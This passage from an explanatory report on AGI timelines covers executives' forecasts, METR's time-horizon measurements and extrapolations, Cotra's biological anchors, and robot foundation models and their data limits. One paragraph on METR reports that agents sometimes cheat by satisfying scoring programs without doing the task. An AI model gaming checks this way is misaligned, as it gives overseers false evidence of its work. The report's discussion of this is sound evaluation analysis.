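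The rules for settling the questions probably matter less. Metaculus can accept a developer's claim, and developers have commercial reasons to make one, so its question could settle sooner than LEAP's, which needs the panel's agreement. But a laboratory with a capable system may see no point in having it build a toy Ferrari, which would delay the date on Metaculus.

Different respondents and the breadth of LEAP's target could together explain most of the twenty-year gap. Nobody can tell how much each contributes until the same people answer both questions. The comparison is not evidence that physical work will be automated before desk work.

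### What company heads mean by their dates

The heads of AI companies see new systems before anyone else, but they also raise money on what those systems might become. 80,000 Hours takes both into account, counting them among the people who have been most right about recent progress but finding them consistently too optimistic. The company heads' dates are hard to compare because each has a different system in mind.

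Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Wall Street Journal's magazine in October 2026 that he expects AGI in two to three years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he had said five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030 in May 2026. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that he defines AGI as having the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he proposes training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

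In January 2026 Hassabis used a broader definition. At Davos he added "physical intelligence", gave elite athletes as the standard, and said that robotics was still far from it (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*). Neither report of the October interview mentions physical abilities. He may have become more hopeful about robots, or he may have dropped the physical requirement, in which case some of the change in his date reflects an easier target.

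Hassabis has a commercial interest, since Google sells the Gemini models that his laboratory builds. According to Tom's Guide, he also acknowledged that he had chosen some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, so his date is partly a warning and not quite a median estimate. In April he said that AI still lacked continuous learning from experience, reliable memory and consistent reasoning. Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to agents that carry out tasks in many steps, but that ability does not mean those three problems have been solved.

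His co-founder Shane Legg has barely changed his forecast in fifteen years. IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*, a Chinese news report from 2023, traces his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 to a blog post from late 2011. In September 2026 he said he was still "comfortable" with it, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. At the time he was launching an institute at DeepMind to study the deployment of AGI, so he too has a professional stake in the subject.

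Legg's date is for "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks that most people can typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expects "full AGI", which could also develop new scientific theories or compose symphonies, three to six years later. Counting from 2028, that is 2031 to 2034. Hassabis' Einstein test belongs with full AGI, so the two founders' dates for the same system are several years apart, although both seem to say 2028. Legg's standard for minimal AGI is still strict, because the system would have to pass a broad set of ordinary cognitive tasks, and teams of people with full access to it would then have to search for months without finding a weak point.

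Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, according to Free Press Journal, which puts the date between January 2027 and January 2028. It is unclear from the quote whether the tasks include physical ones. FutureSearch lists him among the people whose dates moved later between 2025 and 2026. Amodei sells AI models, but in September 2026 he called for companies to slow the release of the most advanced ones, so a wish to attract customers can't fully explain what he says.

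CNA mentions recent claims from executives at Nvidia and OpenAI that AGI already exists, which Legg called premature. In January, an interviewer asked Hassabis about a similar view held by Sam Altman, and Hassabis answered that nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term.

### A sceptic who accepts the definition

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, wrote in mid-2026 that AGI would not arrive this decade and was "not even close". He also has a professional interest, since his public reputation depends partly on such criticism. But he adopts Hassabis' January definition and bases his argument on the reasons Hassabis gave then, which were that AI systems had not produced a new theory of physics or a new kind of art, and that robots were far from human physical skill.

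The January and May forecasts overlap at 2031, although Marcus presents them as if two different men had made them. Five to ten years from January 2026 is 2031 to 2036, and "2030 plus or minus a year" is 2029 to 2031. The October forecast of 2028 or 2029 contradicts January's, unless the definition changed.

His point about creativity is difficult to refute with the kind of result that AI laboratories usually announce. Hassabis had already discounted AI's solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, because he considered inventing a deep conjecture much harder than proving one. By that standard, even a long series of proofs would not refute his point, although it would weaken any broader claim that language models can't do original mathematics. The objection about robotics depends on separate evidence, because a system that passed the Einstein test but couldn't pick up a cup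 still would not be AGI under the January definition.

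## Extrapolating measured progress in language models

Forecasters can also estimate a date by measuring what AI systems can do now, working out how fast this has been growing, and extending the trend. The best-known measure comes from METR, the research organisation whose eight-hour software tasks featured in LEAP's forecasts. This measure expresses AI ability in hours of skilled human work, so forecasters can estimate when the trend will reach a working week or a working year.

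### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from single steps that take seconds to projects of up to 30 hours. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis, reports that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

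METR then runs an AI agent about six times on every task. Agents succeed more often on short tasks, so METR fits a logistic curve for each model, linking the probability of success p to the task's length t:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

Here α is the model's ability and β is how much harder tasks get each time their length doubles. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β, and this t is the 50% time horizon. When p is 80%, the left side is ln 4, about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

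Horizons at different success rates can differ greatly. On METR's older suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The curve through those two points has a β of about 0.4 and, extended to 99% success, gives a horizon of about seven seconds.

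That last figure depends heavily on the choice of curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) considers a simpler one, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. Its chance of completing a task of t minutes is then 2^(−t/T), where T is the 50% horizon in minutes. For Opus 4.5 this would give an 80% horizon of 93 minutes instead of METR's 27, and a 99% horizon of about four minutes instead of seven seconds. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one. Marcus therefore has a point when he objects, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that a chart of 50% success does not address reliability, which he considers the main weakness of these systems.

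A 50% horizon describes an agent's average success on tasks of that length, and its odds can vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore turn only some of its failures into successes. The horizon is also based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

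### From thirty seconds to a working week

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (date of test) | at least 16 hours |
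| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The recent figures are much less certain than the early ones. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To locate a horizon, METR needs both tasks the model passes and tasks it fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. METR now warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks. Human data is also limited, since METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more when it introduced the suite in January.

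Agents also sometimes cheat by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. METR looks for these runs and rescores them after human review. Suppose an agent passes a 20-hour task in four of six runs, but cheats in two of those four. Counting the cheats as failures cuts its success rate from 67% to 33%. Neither rate is obviously right, because the agent might have been able to do the task without cheating. Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of these decisions can change a time horizon by hours.

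METR responded with a new set of tests in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes them. METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from press coverage of that update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which also gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

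Earlier estimates of the doubling time vary more. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the metric, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 data gave a doubling time of 196 days over the same period but 89 days for models since 2024. In March METR corrected an error in its fits, lowering some recent horizons by up to 20%, so the 89-day estimate is probably a little too short.

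### Extending the line to a year of work

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, counts a working year as 2,000 hours. From the 16 hours of Claude Mythos Preview, that is a factor of 125. Since log₂ 125 is about 7, the horizon has to double seven times. METR's interval for that model runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, which changes the number of doublings to 7.9 or 5.2. Counting from March 2026 gives these dates:

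| Horizon in March 2026 | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | February 2028 | October 2028 | October 2030 |
| 16 hours | November 2027 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| 55 hours | June 2027 | December 2027 | March 2029 |

The projected date depends more on the doubling time than on the starting point. Starting from 16 hours, the slowest rate gives a date 29 months later than the fastest, while moving from one end of METR's interval to the other shifts the date by 8 to 19 months. Requiring a higher success rate also delays the date. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the same model's 80% horizon at four hours, which adds two doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the date for a year of work at 80% success would be March 2029.

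The result for GPT-6 Astra allows a rough check of these rates. A horizon of 16 hours in March, doubling every four months, would have reached a little over 40 hours by early September, which is close to the working week that the press reported. Doubling every 89 days would have given about 60 hours, and doubling every seven months would have given 28 hours. The result favours the four-month rate in the middle column, but only weakly, because METR changed its tasks between March and September and the reported figure is a round number.

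Some people who used the trend this year still made forecasts that were too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post from early 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra wrote that she had predicted a best time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. A month after she made the forecast, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, which she took as a sign that 24 was too low.

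All these dates assume that the doubling time stays fixed. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28, and the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in December 2027. If each later one takes 10% more time instead, seven doublings take 38 months and the date is May 2029. In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings would take only 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the formula gives an infinite horizon in July 2029. It is hard to tell these three cases apart from a handful of noisy measurements.

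METR argues for an exponential trend, the straight line on its logarithmic chart, because it fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. METR also tried an S-shaped curve but could not estimate from the data where it would level off, because no slowdown had yet appeared. This is a reasonable case for using the exponential as a default, but it gives no reason to expect the trend to hold for another seven doublings.

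A tenfold increase in time horizon may also not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data, rather than assumed, how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps on METR's chart. Among tasks that take hundreds of hours, difficulty could level off again, in which case models' horizons would grow quickly, or it could rise unusually steeply. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the past exponential growth, but they see no reason in principle why the same relationship should hold for longer tasks.

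### Why a year-long software horizon would not be general AI

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and projected that AI would complete month-long software tasks within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* criticized many readers for taking this as confirmation that AGI would arrive in that time. The projection alone does not support that conclusion. METR's human workers start each task without background, as a new hire or freelancer would, and an employee who knows the project may need far less time. Most jobs also involve working with other people and produce results that no program can score.

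A 2,000-hour standard may be too strict in one respect, because few employees ever do a single indivisible task that lasts a year. METR counts a task as long only if it cannot be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. An AI system with a horizon of a few weeks could take over much desk work if it also had the context and judgement the work requires, but METR's original tasks hardly test for those.

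Horizons also differ between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared software with other areas, using data that METR considered less robust. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at a similar rate. Tesla's driving software was improving more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. At that rate, seven doublings take almost twelve years, compared with a little over two years at one doubling every four months. Driving is only one physical skill, and no single driving task lasts 2,000 hours, but the difference is a reason not to apply a date from the software chart to robots. For questions about videos, METR found that the time a person needs barely predicts whether an AI will succeed, so a horizon may not mean much there.

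Even within software research, tidy tasks make AI look more capable than it is. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledged between its original task suite and real work. The agents didn't have to coordinate or compete, they rarely had to conserve a limited resource, and few tasks penalised mistakes. METR's November tests partly addressed this objection. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

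Naam uses results from inside the AI companies to estimate that agents reach 80% success on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's chart gives task lengths 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of this gap comes from whose time is counted, because a specialist can be up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. Even a tenfold difference leaves a factor of three or four, which comes from the messiness of real work.

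Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than those measured on the benchmark. The evidence is mixed. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The October agents thus did better on the longer tasks than the March agents had done on tasks half as long, so the horizon at that level of success must have more than doubled in seven months. The slow growth Naam describes is at 80% success, and both can be true if agents are learning to do more hard tasks without becoming much more reliable on easy ones. Success also varied with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run its models.

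### Cotra's biological anchors

Before METR had measured a trend to extrapolate, the most detailed forecast was based on computing power. In 2020 Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a draft report on when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation the training would take, so she used the human brain and its history as reference points, or "anchors".

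The smallest anchor is the computation a human brain does during childhood and youth. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does about 10²⁴ in 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. The largest anchor is all the computation done by our ancestors' nervous systems over the course of evolution, which she put at about 10⁴¹ operations. Her other anchors fall between these two. Some are estimates for a neural network about as large as the brain, and they depend on how long the network must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. Another is based on the amount of information in the human genome. She weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it, which gave a probability distribution for the computation that training would need with the methods of 2020.

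She then projected three trends. Hardware would get cheaper, better algorithms would reduce the computation needed, and developers would spend more. The event becomes affordable in the first year when

spending × operations per dollar ≥ operations needed

and the chance of transformative AI by a certain year is roughly the share of the distribution that developers can afford by then. If hardware and algorithms each improve by a factor of two every two and a half years, and spending doubles every two years, which is close to what she assumed, the affordable amount doubles 1.3 times a year. Each extra factor of ten in the requirement then delays the date by about two and a half years. The extreme anchors are 17 factors of ten apart, or more than 40 years, so the weights largely determine the answer.

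In 2020, Cotra's median forecast was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, because she had seen fast progress and no sign that making networks larger would stop improving them, and had come to think that training might need less computation. She had also begun to picture a less demanding milestone, AI that greatly speeds up AI research, so part of the shift came from a change in what she was forecasting.

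Sceptics of the method doubt that we can learn much about computers from the brain. Evolution and gradient descent work differently, and an engineer may find a way to produce the same ability with much less computation, or have enough computing power but lack a necessary idea. Cotra defended the anchors as giving a wide range instead of a single requirement. They cannot do much more than that, and unlike METR's chart, they provide no intermediate measurements that would quickly show a forecaster to be wrong.

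### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, builds on METR's chart. Its forecasting model, released in December 2025, projects a leading AI company's computing power, research staff and software efficiency, and combines them into a single measure of progress. It then converts that measure into a time horizon, using a fit to the horizons of past AI models. Another setting determines whether each doubling of the horizon takes less progress than the one before, as in the accelerating case above.

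Next, the forecasters choose the horizon at which AI would count as an "automated coder". A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Because real projects are messier than METR's tasks, the required horizon can be much longer than any project a programmer does. In the model, the company's research speeds up as AI does more of the coding, so AI reaches later horizons sooner. The group runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain settings, which produces a spread of dates that each forecaster can adjust by judgement.

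In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, after new measurements led the group to estimate a doubling time of four to four and a half months. The simple extrapolation gives a similar date, July 2028, but this is weak confirmation because both forecasts rely on the same chart and the group doesn't define the milestone as a 2,000-hour horizon.

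Press reports sometimes give the forecast date for one milestone as the date for another. An automated coder does one kind of work at an AI company. People there might still choose which experiments to run, and the system need not be able to do an accountant's job, let alone a plumber's. In the model, AI surpasses people at research later, and at all cognitive work after that. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a simplified version of the model by a METR researcher, which forecasts the near-full automation of AI research and development. That covers more than coding, so its dates aren't comparable with Kokotajlo's.

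### Whether the inputs will keep growing

The trend line and the models all depend on developers continuing to add computing power and improve their methods. Each step up in scale needs more money, chips and electricity than the last. Part of the speed of progress since 2024 may have come from developers shifting computing power into reinforcement learning, which they can do only once. When reinforcement learning already takes a large share of the computing budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

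METR looked for signs of a slowdown at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data, and published the results in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty, and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusions about the cause, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The index also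 covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement.

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would greatly slow progress over the following 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Even if it is right, a 40-hour horizon that doubles every four months would reach only 320 hours in that time, about two months of work. Growth from there to 2,000 hours would depend on what developers can still add after the 12 months.

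## Robot experiments and the transfer of language-model methods to physical work

METR's chart shows progress on software tasks and gives no date for when a robot will be able to clear a table. But many of the leading robot models now start out as language models, so some of that progress could carry over to physical work. How much carries over depends on whether robots can learn movement, force and contact from the data developers can collect, and roboticists disagree about whether they can.

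### From a language model to a robot controller

To build a robot foundation model, developers usually begin with a vision-language model, which is a language model also trained on images. This model can tell a plate from a napkin but has not been trained to produce movements. To teach it, operators guide robots by remote control (teleoperation) through tasks such as folding a towel while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. The model then learns to predict what the operator did next. The result is a vision-language-action model, the most common type of robot foundation model.

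Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model of this type from the American company Physical Intelligence. Its training raises the average of

log π(next movements | recent observations, instructions)

over all the recordings, where π is the probability the model gives to the movements that followed. This is the rule that trains a language model to predict the next token, with movements in place of words.

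A model can represent a movement as a series of tokens or as a continuous trajectory. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, divided each dimension of a movement into numbered steps and wrote the numbers as tokens, as a chatbot writes words. Tokens make training stable, but writing them one at a time is too slow for an arm that needs 50 commands a second. π0.7 therefore uses tokens only in training, to teach its large vision-language part about movement. A smaller network, the "action expert", produces the movements as continuous trajectories. It starts from random numbers and shifts them, in five steps, towards a trajectory like those in the data. This method, called flow matching, works even when a task has several right answers. If half the operators reached around a cup on the left and half on the right, a model that predicted the average would hit the cup, while flow matching can produce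 either path.

Suppose someone tells a two-armed robot to clear a table, putting rubbish in one bin and dishes in another. A high-level network processes the scene and writes the next step, such as "pick up the plate". An image generator can then draw what the cameras should see a few seconds later, with the gripper closed on the plate's rim. The controller takes in the camera images, the joint positions, the written step, the generated image, and labels specifying fast, top-quality work without mistakes. It returns 50 commands, enough for one second of movement. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before switching to a newer plan, so if the plate slips, the next plan starts from the plate's new position. Once the plate is in its bin, the high-level network writes the next step.

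Speed and quality labels let the developers use data they would once have thrown away. A model that copies clumsy demonstrations becomes clumsy, but if each recording has a quality score, the model can learn to tell good work from bad, and its users can ask for good work. Some of the extra data came from robots practising alone. In late 2025 Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to improve an earlier model's success rate and speed on particular tasks. Ai and colleagues then added recordings of that practice to π0.7's training data. The general model matched the specialised models at making espresso, and it folded more laundry and assembled more boxes per hour.

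### Success rates in familiar and unfamiliar settings

On tasks from its training data, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time. On new tasks, or familiar tasks with a robot that had never done them, Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60–80%. This difference matters more in long chores. If a chore has five steps and the robot can't recover from a failed one, a 90% success rate per step gives a 59% chance of finishing, while 70% per step gives 17%.

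The company tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data, using 14 scenarios of three to six instructions each. It followed clearly more of the instructions than its two predecessors. To check that it wasn't just repeating patterns from its training data, the researchers also asked it to clear a table by putting the dishes in the rubbish and the rubbish in the dish bin. The earlier models struggled to depart from the usual sorting in their data, and π0.7 did much better.

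In one experiment, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although none of its laundry training data came from those arms. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, with an average of 375 hours of experience on other robots, succeeded 80.6% of the time on their first attempts with the same arms. But the operators were steering an awkward machine by remote control, and almost any of them could have folded the shirt by hand, so matching them is a much lower standard than matching a person who folds by hand.

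It is also hard to say how new the "new" tasks were. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their data set is too large and varied to be certain that it contains nothing similar. Success also depends partly on how a person words the instructions. According to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, an early air fryer experiment had a 5% success rate, and half an hour spent rewording the instructions raised this to 95%.

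All these results come from Physical Intelligence itself. Its commercial service is more modest, because customers of the programme announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) upload recordings of their own task and adapt the model to it.

Independent tests show weaker results, though mostly for older models. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) had four publicly available models, including π0.5 (a predecessor of π0.7) and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. The best model took about seven times as long per item as a person operating the same arm remotely, and the data did not show whether π0.5 or GR00T was better. According to *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), a presentation of the same benchmark, a human had to step in about every four minutes. Arkhangelskiy adapted each model with its default recipe, so the models' developers might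 have got better results.

He also explains why published success rates deserve caution. In 13 recent papers he surveyed, researchers typically ran each test 10 to 20 times, and none gave a margin of error. If a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Detecting a five-point difference between two robots by counting successes would take 600 to 1,500 pairs of attempts for each object. Arkhangelskiy instead records how long every operation takes and compares the full spread of times, which distinguishes a 20-second success from a three-minute one. With that method, 25 to 30 runs per object were enough to separate some of the models.

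### Chatbots at the controls

In 2026 general language models also became competitive at controlling robots, without the training on demonstrations that π0.7 needed. They usually control a robot by writing programs that move it. On a set of robot tests by Anthropic, the scores of its own chat models, which had no robotics training, rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. On a good run, such a model could slowly walk a four-legged robot through a maze.

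Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes an outside test of this approach on ten simulated household and industrial tasks. Each language model had five practice runs per task, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports results for nine models. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models got full marks for steering the robot through a warehouse, though a separate controller kept it balanced. But none put any laundry into the washing machine, and together they racked five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers.

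*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models commercially, combines several benchmarks into an index. General language models now hold the index's top two places. On five benchmarks Playground has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months.

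Playground's headline figure is a more than ninefold rise, over those three months, in the odds that the best system beats an older model, π0. The odds reached about 104 to 1, so they must have been at most about 11 or 12 to 1 before. The best system therefore went from winning around 92% of comparisons to winning 99%, which is real progress but doesn't mean that robots became nine times as useful. Playground also finds that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. It calculates that another year of progress at the pace set since September would let the best system complete 90% of the hardest tasks in one prominent test on physical robots. But that pace comes from three months in which two strong language models appeared, so it may reflect a single jump rather than a lasting trend.

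### Whether robots follow scaling laws

Developers of language models could plan years ahead because the models' prediction error fell predictably as they added data and computing power. Such a scaling law typically has the form

error = E + A / Dᵅ

where D is the amount of data, E is an error that no amount of data removes, and A and α are constants found by experiment. If α is 0.1, every tenfold increase in data removes about a fifth of the remaining avoidable error. With a similar law for robots, a forecaster could estimate how much data a reliable household robot would need.

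In the π0.7 experiments, Ai and colleagues sorted recordings of laundry folding by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of them and on the full set. Models trained with quality labels kept improving as the data grew, while models trained without them could get worse. This suggests that more data helps if developers label its quality. But the experiment covered one task and a roughly threefold range of data, and average quality fell as quantity rose, so it gives no basis for predicting the effect of a thousand times more data.

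In another experiment, the model still did well on new tasks after the researchers removed a random fifth of the robot data, but its performance dropped substantially when they instead removed the fifth with the greatest variety of tasks. Hours of recording may therefore be the wrong measure of data for a scaling law, because a robot probably learns more from one hour in each of a thousand kitchens than from a thousand hours in one kitchen.

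A law for prediction error might not help much in predicting how often a robot succeeds, either. A language model that picks a slightly worse word usually still produces a usable sentence, but a gripper that closes a millimetre too early can drop a glass.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks a shortage of data will hold robots back for much longer than many investors expect. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time contained about one year of recordings. He notes that if robot data grew by one year of recordings each year, robots would take 100,000 years to catch up.

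Robot data sets are much smaller than the text data sets used to train language models. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) puts the training data for one of Meta's Llama language models at 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, which would take someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, roughly 90,000 years to read. The review gives about a million episodes for Open X-Embodiment, a robot data set that Google DeepMind and other laboratories pooled in 2023. If an episode lasts 30 seconds on average, the whole set would take a little under one year to play.

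Newer data sets are larger but contain different kinds of data. The robotics company Nature Will (2026) claims in a press release that it trained a model on more than a million hours of data recorded from people's own viewpoint. That is 114 years, about an eight-hundredth of the text total. Recordings of people also contain no motor commands. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data from parcel-sorting robots in four years.

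A fleet of robots could collect data much faster. If N robots each record useful data for a fraction u of the time, they would need 90,000 / (N × u) years to match the text.

| Robots recording | Eight hours a day, 250 days a year | 16 hours a day, every day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 390 years | 135 years |
| 10,000 | 39 years | about 14 years |
| 100,000 | about 4 years | 16 months |

Teleoperation on this scale would take almost 800 million hours of work. At $20 an hour, wages would total about $16 billion, which a few large companies could afford. Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years illustrates the size of the gap. It would be a realistic forecast only if nobody ever collected data faster. If the total started at one year's worth of data and doubled every year, it would pass 90,000 years' worth in less than 17 years.

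No one knows whether robots need that much data. A robot model that starts from a vision-language model has already learned from text and pictures what a plate is and where it belongs, so it needs robot data mainly for the movements. A person learns to handle objects in a few years of childhood. But 90,000 years of sorting parcels would contain far less variety than the internet does, and the π0.7 experiments suggest that variety matters a great deal.

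### Simulation, video, working robots and engineering

Simulation produces data much more cheaply than teleoperation and works extremely well for some kinds of movement. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* describes a drone whose controller learned to race through millions of attempts in a simple physics simulator. On a real course in Abu Dhabi, the drone posted faster times than three former human world champions. Goldberg accepts simulation for flying and walking robots but calls it notoriously unreliable for handling objects, because the result depends on friction and tiny deformations that engineers can hardly measure. The test by Artificial Analysis has the same weakness, since some of the failed grasps could be due to how the simulator handles contact.

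Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, which would be more than a third of the text total if robots could learn from all of it. He objects that software can't accurately recover the three-dimensional motion of fingers and objects from a flat image. Developers have since found ways to use video without recovering every motion. π0.7's image generator learned from web images and video what a scene should look like after a step. Its pictures enabled the robot to do some tasks, such as moving food from a microwave to a fridge when all the training data showed food moving from the fridge to the microwave. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes a controller built from a model trained largely on video. The company reports that the controller achieved the highest success rate on a leaderboard run by NVIDIA, with less than half the weights of the best earlier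 open model. Video can therefore help a robot work out what should happen next, but developers still need data that links this to motor commands.

Robots that already do paid work can supply this kind of data. Goldberg's examples are Waymo's driverless taxis and Ambi's parcel sorters, which improve with the data they collect and can then take on related tasks. But a general-purpose robot can't collect data at work until it is good enough for someone to employ it. The results for π0.7 support part of his argument. When Ai and colleagues trained the model without recordings of robots working on their own, it did worse on all the tasks they compared.

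Goldberg would get robots into work sooner by combining learning with conventional engineering, such as explicit calculations of how to move an arm to a point without hitting anything. Engineers can test and repair each conventional part separately, and can often guarantee how it behaves. He expects pure learning to prevail eventually, so his disagreement with its supporters is about timing. He also has a commercial interest, since Ambi sells machines that combine the two approaches. The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists over whether to combine them or rely on learning alone. Elon Musk and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang expect humanoid robots that rely on learning to replace factory workers within a few years.

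Laurente-Ticong describes a small experiment that shows how much conventional software can matter. A group called Robocurve gave GPT-6 Astra's successor better tools for controlling a pair of robot arms, which let it adjust their speed and send several commands at once.

The model itself stayed the same. It stood three bottles upright in all ten attempts, up from five of ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four. Ten attempts is a small sample, but a fourfold gain in speed without new robot data suggests that the shortage of such data is not the only thing limiting robots.

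### Brooks's case that robots need touch

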